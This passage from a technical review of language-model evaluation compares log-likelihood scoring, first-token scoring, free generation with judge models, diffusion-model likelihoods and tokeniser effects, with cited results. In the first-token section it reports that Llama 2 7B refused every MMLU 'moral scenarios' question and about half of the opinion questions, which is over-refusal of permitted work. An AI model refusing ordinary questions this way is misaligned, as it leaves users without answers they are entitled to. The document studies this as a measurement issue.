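The usual score counts only the standard split of an answer into tokens, so it is always a little too low, by an amount that varies between answers. Suppose a model gives the standard split of Togo a probability of 0.30 and its other splits a combined 0.04, while the figures for Benin are 0.32 and 0.01. Benin gets the higher usual score, but the model would write Togo more often, with a probability of 0.34 against 0.33.

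Cao and Rimell argued in 2021 that evaluations should use the full sum over splits. How much this matters seems to depend on the length of the text. For "Hello, world", almost all the probability is on the standard split. Vieira and colleagues found a larger effect on 4,000 bytes from Wikipedia articles. Counting other splits reduced the number of bits needed to encode each byte, where fewer bits mean better prediction, from 0.76 to 0.64 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and from 0.66 to 0.53 for one with 8 billion. They report that the most probable split was often not the standard one. Bits per byte measure prediction, not answer accuracy, and the effect on a one-word answer is probably much smaller.

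The same idea makes it possible to convert a token model into one that predicts characters or bytes. Suppose the text so far is "Hello, worl". GPT-2's tokeniser splits this in an unusual place, and greedy decoding then produces "worlwide". The conversion instead considers every token sequence that begins with these characters, including those whose last token runs past the end, such as one ending in the token for " world". There are 36,608 such sequences for GPT-2, but one of them has 98% of the probability. Adding up their probabilities gives the probability of "Hello, worl". Doing the same for "Hello, world" and dividing the second total by the first gives the probability that the next character is "d".

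Longer strings have too many sequences to add up, so the algorithm keeps only the most probable ones at each step. About eight groups of sequences were enough for the four models that Vieira and colleagues tested. The conversion slows the model down. The smallest model processed 115 bytes per second with two groups and 5 with 128. The vocabulary reduction of Chijiwa and colleagues also produces single-byte models.

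After conversion, every model makes four predictions to produce "Togo", and a trailing space in the prompt no longer disrupts the answer. But greedy decoding can still choose the wrong answer. In the Kampala example, the letter "N" would have a probability of 0.60, because two names start with it, and greedy decoding would again end on Nairobi. This would happen for every model with those probabilities, whatever its tokeniser. The tester still has to score complete names to get the right answer. Conversion also can't undo the effect a tokeniser had during training.

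### Different words for one answer

Adding up the probabilities of all the ways to split a string into tokens accounts for only one wording of an answer, and an answer can have several. Suppose the question is who delivers letters, and a model gives "postman" a probability of 0.25, "mail carrier" 0.20, "letter carrier" 0.15 and "courier" 0.30. The three correct wordings total 0.60. But if the candidates are "postman" and "courier", "courier" wins under log-likelihood scoring, because the synonyms take probability away from "postman". Holtzman and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it surface form competition.

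One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the correct wordings, but the tester has to list them first. Jiang and colleagues collected alternative names from Wikidata and accepted any of them. This works for countries and people but is harder for ordinary phrases. Kauf and Ivanova mention "computer" and "laptop" as competing words, and they expect scoring to work best on multiple-choice questions and on pairs of nearly identical sentences.

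Restricting the test to one-token answers doesn't solve this problem either, as "Labor" and "Labour" showed in LAMA.

### Likelihoods for diffusion models

A masked diffusion model can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order, and the order can change the answer's probability. Suppose that "Togo" and "Benin" are two tokens each. Working from the left, the model gives "To" a probability of 0.4 and then "go" 0.9, for a total of 0.36. Working from the right, it gives "go" 0.1 and then "To" 0.9, for a total of 0.09. The two totals would be equal in a perfectly consistent model, but training doesn't guarantee this. If "Benin" gets 0.20 in either order, the order determines which answer scores higher.

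If the model picks the order at random, the probability of an answer is the average of its probabilities under every possible order. This average is easy to compute for two tokens, but an answer of 20 tokens has more than two billion billion orders, even if the model fills only one position at a time. Each order needs its own series of calls to the model, so nobody can compute the exact average for an answer that long.

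Testers therefore use the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which is also the quantity that training optimises. It averages the log-probabilities over random orders, and a tester can estimate it from a sample. The average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so the result is at most the true value. How far below it falls can differ between answers:

| Score, converted back to a probability | Togo | Benin | Choice |
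|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 0.18 | 0.20 | Benin |
| Exact, random order | 0.225 | 0.20 | Togo |
| Exact, left to right | 0.36 | 0.20 | Togo |
| Exact, right to left | 0.09 | 0.20 | Benin |

Turok and colleagues point out a second problem with the bound. It assumes a random order, but the main diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, fill positions by a fixed rule, for example taking the most confident prediction first. If the rule is deterministic, only one order is possible for any given text, so the sum over orders has a single term.

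An answer's likelihood is straightforward to compute when a deterministic rule chooses which position to fill next. The tester starts with every answer position masked. At each step, the rule chooses a position, and the tester records the log-probability of the correct token there and writes that token in. Once no masks are left, the sum of the recorded values is the exact log-probability of the answer when the model generates with that rule and samples its tokens. The method doesn't cover rules that choose positions at random or that mask a token again after filling it.

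Turok and colleagues scored the same LLaDA model in three ways on six multiple-choice tests. Average accuracy was 54.3% with the ELBO, 56.8% with the most confident prediction taken first, and 58.5% with predictions taken from left to right. On the LSAT reading comprehension test, the three scores were 55.4%, 60.2% and 65.1%. On HellaSwag, they were within a point of each other. The team used only tests whose options average about 18 tokens or more, because the ELBO and the exact likelihood nearly coincide on much shorter answers. The gains therefore apply to long options and would be much smaller for short answers such as the names of capitals.

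Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, found smaller gains. Exact likelihoods raised their diffusion models' average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.1 points. On LAMBADA, where the answer is a single word, the two scores were the same. The choice of score had a larger effect on their main estimate, of how much more training compute a diffusion model needs to predict text as well as an autoregressive one. For the same trained models, the estimate was 17.8 times as much with the ELBO and 12.8 times with the exact likelihood.

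A diffusion model's exact likelihood applies only to one rule for choosing which positions to fill and one number of steps, so a tester has to report both with it. Turok and colleagues also tested a small diffusion model on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. When the model filled positions from left to right, its perplexity was 21 at one position per step and 240 at eight. A rule that prefers positions where the top prediction is well ahead of the second did slightly worse at one position per step (22) but much better at eight (141).

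### The reply from the one-token side

Each of these corrections is a choice, and the choice can change which model comes out ahead. Kauf and Ivanova compared their three versions of pseudo-log-likelihood on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher score:

| Model | Original method | Later pieces masked | Whole word masked |
|---|---|---|---|
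| BERT, base | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| BERT, large | 84.8 | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| RoBERTa, base | 85.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa, large | 86.5 | 87.5 | 85.9 |

The larger BERT model is ahead under the first two methods and behind under the third. Wang and colleagues' results show a similar reversal between two designs of models that write in blocks from left to right and fill masks within each block. Under the ELBO, an ordinary design with blocks of 8 tokens needed 10.1 times the compute of an autoregressive model, and a design with a separate encoder and blocks of 16 needed 9.8 times. Under the exact likelihood, the figures were 5.9 and 6.3.

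Researchers also use different corrections and don't always report them. Turok and colleagues scored PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, without dividing by length, while Wang and colleagues divided by it. The LLaDA paper doesn't state which convention its scores follow, so Turok and colleagues had to infer it from the scores of other models.

Wang and colleagues use higher accuracy as evidence that the exact likelihood is the better scoring rule. A rule that raises accuracy probably does capture more of the information in the model. But if a tester picks the best filling order for each diffusion model, the comparison favours diffusion models, because they have several orders to try and autoregressive models have only one.

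Most scoring choices make no difference when every answer is one token long. Dividing by the number of tokens has no effect, all three versions of pseudo-log-likelihood give the token the same score, and the ELBO is exact because a single masked token can be unmasked in only one order. Dividing by bytes can still change the result, since one-token words can differ in their number of bytes, and synonyms still compete for probability.

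Supporters of scoring can argue that a tester can apply several rules to the same questions and see which conclusions hold. On BLiMP, both RoBERTa models beat both BERT models under all three methods, so that result doesn't depend on the correction. The order of the two BERT models changes with the correction used. A tester who has discarded a third of the questions can't make the same check on them, because the models never answered them.

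## The case for judging the text a model writes

People who use a language model see its text, not its probabilities, so log-likelihood scoring can credit a model with an answer it would never give them. Free generation scores the text itself. The answer can have any length, as in log-likelihood scoring, but splitting probability between synonyms no longer lowers the score, because the program or second language model that grades the text can accept both "postman" and "mail carrier".

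### When the first token isn't the answer

Multiple-choice tests often use a shortcut called first-token scoring. The tester reads the probabilities of the option letters at the first position of the answer and treats the most probable letter as the model's choice. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether this letter matches the answer the model goes on to write.

They tested three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from Mistral AI, all instruction-tuned, meaning they had extra training in following instructions and holding conversations. The questions came from MMLU and OpinionQA, a set of opinion-poll questions from which they kept 414 about public issues. For each question, they recorded the most probable option letter and then had the model write a full response with greedy decoding. They used a classifier to identify the option given in each response. On the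 opinion questions, it was right for 99% of test responses, compared with 55% for simple string matching.

The letter with the highest first-token probability disagreed with the written answer on 66.2% of the opinion questions for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. One cause is that many responses open with a phrase such as "Sure". If "Sure" has nearly all the probability at the first position, the letters share the rest, and the most probable letter may not match the answer that comes later. Refusals also contribute, because the smallest Llama 2 model declined to answer about half of the opinion questions, but first-token scoring can still assign it an opinion. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement for five of the six, but didn't eliminate it.

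On MMLU, which has correct answers, the team could also compare accuracy:

| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

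Accuracy changes much less than the disagreement rate suggests, because many disagreements are between two wrong answers or cancel out across questions. But first-token scoring lowered every model's score, especially those of the smaller Llama 2 models. Llama 2 13B is 11.0 points behind Mistral 7B v0.1 when scored by first token, but only 4.4 points behind when scored by text.

In the follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a larger distortion for Gemma 7B. It scored 30.2% on MMLU when judged by its first token and 50.8% when judged by its text, which moved it from last to second among the four models compared. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its letter came later. The team also read the letter from the third token for Gemma and from the second for Llama 2, which tends to start with a space. This made the choices slightly more stable when the team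 altered the questions, but the written answers were more stable still. For Mistral 7B, whose first-token choice and text mostly agreed, the two methods were about equally stable.

Scoring the text can also hide what a model knows. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question in the subject "moral scenarios", so its text scored zero there. That score fairly reflects what a user would get, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could tell the right option from the wrong ones.

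The problem persists in newer models, but its severity varies. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, recorded how often the most probable first token on MMLU was an option letter. It was a letter in 85.9% of cases for Qwen 2 7B, 10.7% for Phi-4 and 9.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. It was never a letter for Gemma 2 9B, which always opened with "The".

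An experiment on Gemma 4 31B suggests that an instruction-tuned model's first token is often a matter of style. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the model had to begin its solutions to GSM8K problems with one of its 20 most probable first tokens, and could then continue freely. The instruction-tuned version gave nearly all its probability to one first token, yet it was about as accurate with any of the others. The version without instruction tuning fell from 70% accuracy with its most probable first token to 55% with its twentieth.

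### Three scores for one model

In 2023, a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA models much lower MMLU scores than Meta had reported. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the programs that testers used to run MMLU. There were three, and each defined the model's answer differently:

- The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D and ignored every other token.
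- HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, had the model generate its answer and compared that with the correct letter. If the model's most probable token was "Zygote", it scored nothing, even if the correct letter was ahead of the other three.
- The Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, compared the log-likelihoods of the whole options, each consisting of a letter and its text, with length normalisation as an option.

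LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% with the original program, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the Harness. Falcon 40B scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%, so LLaMA was ahead with the first two but behind with the Harness.

The original program reads probabilities and HELM reads generated text, yet their scores stayed within 2.4 points of each other for all eight models, so this episode doesn't support the warning against reading probabilities that is sometimes drawn from it. Scoring whole options produced the outlying results. All eight were base models, without instruction tuning, and each prompt included five solved examples that ended in a letter, so the models were likely to begin their answers with one. The prompts also differed slightly between the programs, which may explain some of the gaps. EleutherAI later changed the Harness to match the original program.

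Instruction-tuned models made it harder to choose between judging generated text and comparing token probabilities. Mai and Liang's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported scores for all 57 subjects, where HELM had previously covered five. Every model had to generate the answer letter as text. Mai and Liang stopped using token probabilities, which one of HELM's older methods had relied on, because many developers no longer provided them to outside testers. They gave every model the same five solved examples per subject, but Claude 3 still replied in complete sentences, so to compare it fairly they added an instruction to its prompt to answer with a single letter. HELM's scores differed by up to 5 points from those that developers had reported.

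The LM Evaluation Harness can run the same task as multiple choice or as free generation. But according to its guide to *chat templates*, tasks based on log-likelihoods, such as MMLU, don't run on the chat interfaces through which developers offer many models. Testers therefore have to judge those models by the text they write. Since July 2025, the Harness has also been able to remove a model's reasoning before scoring the answer, according to the release notes for EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026).

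The research group Epoch AI compared how popular frameworks run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The frameworks typically let the model write at length, then use regular expressions (text-matching patterns) to find the answer letter. Their prompts and sampling settings differ. When Epoch AI tried several combinations on one reasoning model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions, that spread could be due to chance.

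### Answers with and without written steps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer in one token, it can't write down intermediate results and build on them. Prompting a model to write out its steps before answering is called chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) had three models answer the same questions with and without written steps, using greedy decoding throughout. For the questions below, Kurtulush limited direct answers to 32 tokens, which leaves almost no room for working, and answers with steps to 2,048.

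| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with steps | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 73.6% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 39.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 84.4% |

Written working also changes how the models compare on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The gap between the two Qwen models shrinks from 16.8 points to 2.7, while the gap between Llama and the smaller Qwen grows from 9.3 to 17.5. On MMLU, where many questions ask for a fact, both gaps change by only about two points. Working helped Qwen 2.5 32B more on GSM8K problems with more steps. Without it, the model answered 54.2% of one-step problems correctly, but only 18.0% of those with four to six steps. With it, the model answered more than 90% of both correctly.

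Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* that writing out steps raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B. They also had the models answer directly, without written steps, after adjusting their internal state, and accuracy reached 85% and 86%. These aren't fair test scores, because finding the right adjustment required the correct answers. But the results suggest that a model that gives a wrong direct answer may still be able to reach the right one without written steps.

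A very low score without written reasoning may reflect something other than ability. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 scored 2% on mathematics without written steps and 96% with them. On classifying texts as positive or negative, it scored 3% without them and 79% with them. Because stricter instructions about the format didn't help, the paper concludes that the model can't answer correctly without reasoning. But guessing between two words would score about 50%, so 3% probably means that the model seldom gave either word.

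Asking a model for a direct answer doesn't guarantee one. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and, on most benchmarks, cut it off after 16 more tokens. Even with its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, gave long replies to 79% of the competition mathematics questions when asked for the answer alone. Every long reply the team sampled from it contained a reasoning step. Written steps therefore seemed to improve its accuracy by only 2.7 points over requested answers, but improved it by 16.0 points over forced ones.

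The same thing happened to varying degrees in 29 smaller open-weight models. In about one in five pairs of models, switching from requested to forced answers changed which one gained more from written steps. A tester who merely asks for short answers may therefore be comparing one model's direct answers with another's reasoning.

This makes one-token tests a poor guide to what recent models can do in normal use. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* concludes that most gains in capability since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. Without it, GPT-5.5 correctly answers about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes, according to a summary on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

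A one-token test can still be used to study what happens before a model writes anything, as Piskorz and colleagues did when they moved the useful examples around in the prompt. Written steps would have let a model copy the distant examples next to its answer, which would have hidden the effect they wanted to measure.

### Reading the answer out of the text

When a model writes freely, scoring no longer depends on its first token, but the evaluator has to find the answer in the text. The headline finding in an early draft of Kurtulush's paper was that written steps made models worse on MMLU and on ARC, a science exam. The draft's extraction rule took the first standalone capital letter from A to D. A model that discusses the options in order mentions A first, so the rule returned A whatever the model concluded. When Kurtulush switched to a rule that looked for the letter after the last "Answer",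 the loss disappeared, and written steps changed these scores by between 0 and 4.6 points.

Such errors affect some models more than others. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. They then scored the responses both with regular expressions and with a large judge model, which agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, using regular expressions instead of the judge lowered Qwen 3 32B's score by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places. Gemma 3 4B's score didn't fall, and it rose six places. On mathematics, the regular expressions failed to extract more than 60% of Llama 3 70B's answers, but failed less often on those of smaller Llama models.

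Verbosity is a confound even when a model follows the format. On questions about a passage, the Gemma 3 models almost always wrote "Final answer:" as instructed, but their answers were often too long to match the short reference answers. The three larger models lost between 27 and 31 points this way, which can't happen when the answer is a single token.

Many testers now use a judge model because of these failures. *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a set of exam questions with images, first used regular expressions, which found no answer in about half of the responses, and then passed those to GPT-4o mini. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared both methods with 1,200 human verdicts and then chose judge models.

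But judges make mistakes too. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, Qwen 3 14B agreed with the large judge on 98.6% of MMLU responses, but the smallest Qwen 3 model agreed on only 50.2%, which is about chance, and a 33-billion-parameter model built for judging agreed on 66.6%. Even the better judges were less reliable on free-form answers. On SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B each agreed with the large judge only 81.1% of the time. That error rate can easily exceed the difference between two models, and it becomes a confound if the judge is more accurate on one model's style than on another's.

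Testers also combine the two methods in different ways. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tries regular expressions first and sends a multiple-choice answer to a judge only when they fail to read it. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a language model reads every multiple-choice response, with regular expressions as the fallback. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* excludes answers that neither method can read, which could inflate a score, but it reports how many there were and which method produced each verdict. Readers can therefore check whether one model's score depends on the judge more than another's.

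The second paper's title also points to a limit of the main argument for free generation. Testers usually reach a model through a programming interface, but most people use a chatbot. If scores don't carry over from one to the other, testers may not be judging the text that people see.

### Starting the answer for the model

Supporters of one-token tests argue that an answer prefix addresses the mismatch between first token and text. If the tester starts the model's reply with a prefix such as "Answer: [", the next token should be the answer itself rather than an opening word like "Sure".

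Cappelletti and colleagues tested this with the prefix "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They scored MMLU both by comparing only the option letters and by greedy decoding, which can pick any token.

| Model | Letters only, no prefix | Letters only, prefix | Any token, no prefix | Any token, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 68.4% | 6.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 68.9% | 69.1% | 61.7% | 66.1% |
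| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | 72.1% | 0.0% | 71.4% |
| Phi-4 | 76.4% | 79.7% | 8.9% | 37.0% |

With the prefix, the two scores nearly agree for the first three models, as its supporters expect. But Phi-4's most probable first token was an option letter in only 41.2% of cases even with the prefix, so it ranks first when only option letters count and last when any token does. The prefix ended in a space, which can disrupt some tokenisers, so a different prefix might have suited Phi-4 better. Testers therefore have to check how often each model's first token is a valid answer, rather than assume that one prefix works for every model.

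The team also compared the letters-only scores with free generation, using other language models to read the written answers. With the prefix, first-token scoring was about as accurate as free generation on most of the 14 benchmarks. It fell behind mainly on MathQA and the harder part of ARC, where written reasoning helps. Much of the gap that Wang and colleagues found therefore seems to come from how the reply begins, at least on questions that don't need written reasoning.

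Starting a model's reply for it is also a more reliable way to get a final answer than instructing it to give one. When Ariel and colleagues reworded the instruction, 13% of model pairs on GSM8K swapped places when ranked by how much they gained from written steps. When the team forced an answer by starting the reply, the same rewordings changed the order of only 1%. Starting the reply can itself affect the answers, as one model's answers changed unusually when the team did this. The method also needs an interface that lets the tester start the reply, which not every developer offers.

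Worked examples also help. In the same study, showing the models five questions with bare answers cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. But examples can influence the answer as well as its format. When Wang and colleagues used a prompt with a made-up example that ended in "Answer: C", C was Llama 2 70B's most probable first letter on about 85% of the opinion questions, compared with 32.1% under a strict instruction without an example. The written answers were spread more evenly. Real examples with varied answers should cause less of this bias. Piskorz and colleagues put 50 of them in each prompt, along with an answer prefix, so the first tokens in their test are much more likely to be real answers than when a chat model is given only the question.

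Neither remedy lets the model reason before it answers. On a problem with several steps, a prefix makes the direct answer easier to read but leaves it just as likely to be wrong. Ariel and colleagues recommend measuring models the way their users will run them, which for most users means letting the model write text.

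## Whether a one-token answer removes the influence of the tokeniser

Requiring a one-token answer gives testers control over the answer's length in tokens, which they lack when the model writes freely. But the tokeniser still affects which token counts as the answer, how the question is split into tokens, and what the model learned in training.

### The space before the letter

Many multiple-choice prompts end with "Answer:", and the model's next token should be a letter. Most vocabularies have separate entries for "D" and for "D" with a space in front, which are tokens 35 and 423 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. The tester reads the probabilities of the letters with a space if the prompt stops at the colon, and of the bare letters if the prompt ends with a space. In both versions, the answer is one token and the resulting text is the same. Researchers have used both, and Hugging Face's evaluation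 program Lighteval is inconsistent across datasets.

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two versions on 15 models, with greedy decoding and only the option letters counting as answers. On MMLU, every model scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token, and for 13 of them the gain was statistically significant. Five of the models show the range:

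| Model | Bare letter | Space and letter together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.46 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82% | 74.62% | 1.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17% | 60.28% | 0.11 |

Of the 15 models, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scores highest with the bare letter, and Qwen 2.5 72B scores highest with the space included. The median gain on MMLU is only 0.74 points, so the choice matters there mainly when models have similar scores, as they often do at the top of a ranking. It can matter much more on other benchmarks, where the largest gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text reports this gain on HellaSwag, but its full results show a gain of exactly that size on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the score rose from 63.3% to 75.0%.

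Matching the answer token to the token in the prompt's list of options does not seem to matter much. The list usually has each letter at the start of a line, without a space, so a bare letter in the answer is the same token as the one in the list. This is a reason to expect the bare letter to do better, but it did worse than the letter with a space. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tried putting a space before each letter in the list, so that the list matched the answer token with the space. If the match mattered much, this should have increased the gain from including the space in the answer token, but for Llama 3.1 8B the gain shrank from 2.46 points to 1.36.

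A better explanation is that models learn from text split in the tokeniser's standard way. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, gave a small Llama 3.2 model a prompt ending in "natural language processin". The model gave "g" a probability of 0.002. Its tokeniser keeps "processing" whole, so the word never appeared in pieces in the training text, and the pieces in the prompt were evidence that the next letter was not "g". A space at the end of a prompt misleads a model in the same way, as it did GPT-2 in the proverb about the blind. With a one-token answer, the space suggests that the next token is not a letter.

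This lowers the probability of all four option letters, which wouldn't matter if they kept the same order. But the model was rarely trained to predict letters after a separate space, so its ranking of them is probably less reliable. Its confidence is certainly less reliable. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU was 7.4 points with the bare letter and 1.7 with the space included. The problem is probably worse still in tests where any token can count as the answer, because a token that isn't a letter can then have the highest probability.

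Numeric labels can avoid the problem. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues numbered the options from 1 to 4, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% with both versions of the prompt. Its tokeniser always separates a space from the digit after it, so the model receives the same tokens and predicts the same digit either way. The scores would differ again with a tokeniser that merged spaces with digits.

Written reasoning also reduces the effect. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, the gain fell to 0.47 points and was no longer significant. By the time the model answers, the text usually contains its conclusion, so one letter is far more probable than the others and a small disturbance seldom changes the answer. Solved examples reduced the effect much less. With five in the prompt, all in the same format as the final answer, the gain was still 1.88 points. Shuffling the options, a better-known source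 of instability, changed the model's score by only about one point.

Larger models don't seem to handle broken tokens better than smaller ones. Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the repetition, cut off at the end of a word but in the middle of a token. In Chinese, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 15.4% of the time, compared with 93.9% when the prompt stopped at the previous token boundary. Within each model family, larger models lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones. The team suspects that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokeniser usually splits text, and therefore predict an unusual continuation more strongly after an unusual split.

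In English, a tester can avoid broken tokens by ending the prompt with a complete word and no trailing space. Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14% to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. The same Chinese prompt could therefore end at a token boundary for one model and in the middle of a token for another, even if the correct answer is a single token for both.

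Testers can fix this part of the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend always keeping the space with the letter. The square brackets that Piskorz and colleagues used also work, as long as no tokeniser merges the bracket with the letter. ByteSampler is a more general fix. Like the conversion by Vieira and colleagues, it considers every token sequence consistent with the prompt. With ByteSampler, Qwen3-32B repeated every sentence correctly in Chinese, German and computer code, and required about one extra call to the model per prompt. A simpler method, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the output to begin with that token's text. It reached 99% in Chinese but only 83% in German, because removing one token isn't always enough.

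### The rest of the prompt

The question before a one-token answer may be hundreds of tokens long. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, left the text of the questions unchanged but split it in unusual ways, either at random into smaller pieces or into single characters. They tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. The MMLU scores were:

| Model | Standard split | Random split | Single characters |
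|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7% | 68.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.5% | 43.2% | 30.4% |

Splitting the text into characters lowered Qwen's accuracy by 7.3 points, Llama's by 24.0 and OLMo's by 29.1, which left OLMo not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen's lead over Llama grew from 3.5 points to 20.2.

Zheng and colleagues stress how well the models coped, and Qwen kept 90.8% of its performance, on average, with splits it had never seen in training. But the losses vary between models, which is a problem when comparing them. The losses in the table show that how the question is split can change a one-token answer, and that some models are far more sensitive to the split than others. They don't estimate the error in published scores, because in an ordinary test each model receives its own standard split.

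One-token answers may even increase this sensitivity. All three models kept less of their performance on multiple-choice questions, where they had to give the option directly, than on questions that they answered freely. With text split into single characters, Llama kept 76.8% on the multiple-choice questions and 82.7% on the others. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing freely can soon build on its own text, which is split in the normal way, while a model that answers in one token has no such text. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the two groups of benchmarks also ask different kinds of question.

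An unusual split can also raise a score. Llama 3.1's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". When the team grouped digits from the right instead, as in 1,000,000, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. In another task, the model chose which of four descriptions fitted a piece of code. Splitting the code into single characters raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 82.9%. The model chose from the same four options under both splits, so fixing the answer's length would not have prevented the 14-point change.

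Base and instruction-tuned models also differed in the experiments that made them write longer text. When prompts were split into single characters, base models wrote near-nonsense such as "haviin gauests", while instruction-tuned models wrote normally. Both versions of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat an oddly split word more than 90% of the time, but neither could reliably tell such a word from a misspelt one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions understand the prompt but take it to be full of spelling mistakes, which the base model imitates. A one-token test may hide this difference because a single-letter answer leaves little to misspell.

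It is harder to establish whether ordinary splits cause errors. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model answered wrongly when the second sentence was "Ostriches bury their heads in the sand", and correctly when "hide" replaced "bury", which its tokeniser splits into "b" and "ury". The paper also tests for a pattern across seven tasks and four models by giving each input a penalty for its split words. The best version of this penalty was significantly higher for wrongly answered inputs in 17 of the 28 combinations of task and model.

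This is weak evidence that splitting words causes wrong answers. Tokenisers split rare words, and models would probably find many of those words difficult even if they were whole. A simple count of split words was significantly higher for wrong answers in 12 of the 28 combinations, but so was a count of all the tokens in the input, which suggests that part of the pattern comes from longer inputs being harder. Pawar and colleagues describe bad tokenisation as one weak cause of errors among many.

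### Questions about letters

For some questions, the tokeniser hides what the question asks about. In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) asked seven models about the letters in words and told them to reply only with a number. For example, the position of the first "e" in "cheese", counting from zero, is 2. The words have four to ten letters, so the answer is nearly always a single digit, which most tokenisers keep as one token. With greedy decoding, this is close to a one-token test, but the tokeniser could still directly affect how difficult the question is.

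The models, which date from 2024 or earlier, were most accurate at counting a given letter, averaging 77.3%. They averaged 48.0% at counting the different letters in a word, 43.6% at finding the first occurrence of a letter, and 32.4% at finding the last.

The results support the common explanation for such failures, that the model receives tokens rather than letters, on only some of the tasks. When the models counted a given letter, their accuracy was almost unrelated to the number of tokens in the word (average correlation −0.05). It was more strongly correlated with the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21). When they had to find a letter's position, accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer. For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the seven models, this was the strongest correlation on both position tasks, at about −0.25. A token's vector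 apparently carries more information about which letters are in the token than about where they are.

Zheng and colleagues did find that splitting a prompt into single characters helped Llama 3.1 8B count letters, raising its accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%. The two results are compatible if a model gains from seeing every letter separately but not from seeing a word in three pieces instead of two. A model can also avoid the problem by writing out the spelling before it answers, but it can't do this when its answer is limited to one token.

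### What a tokeniser changes in training

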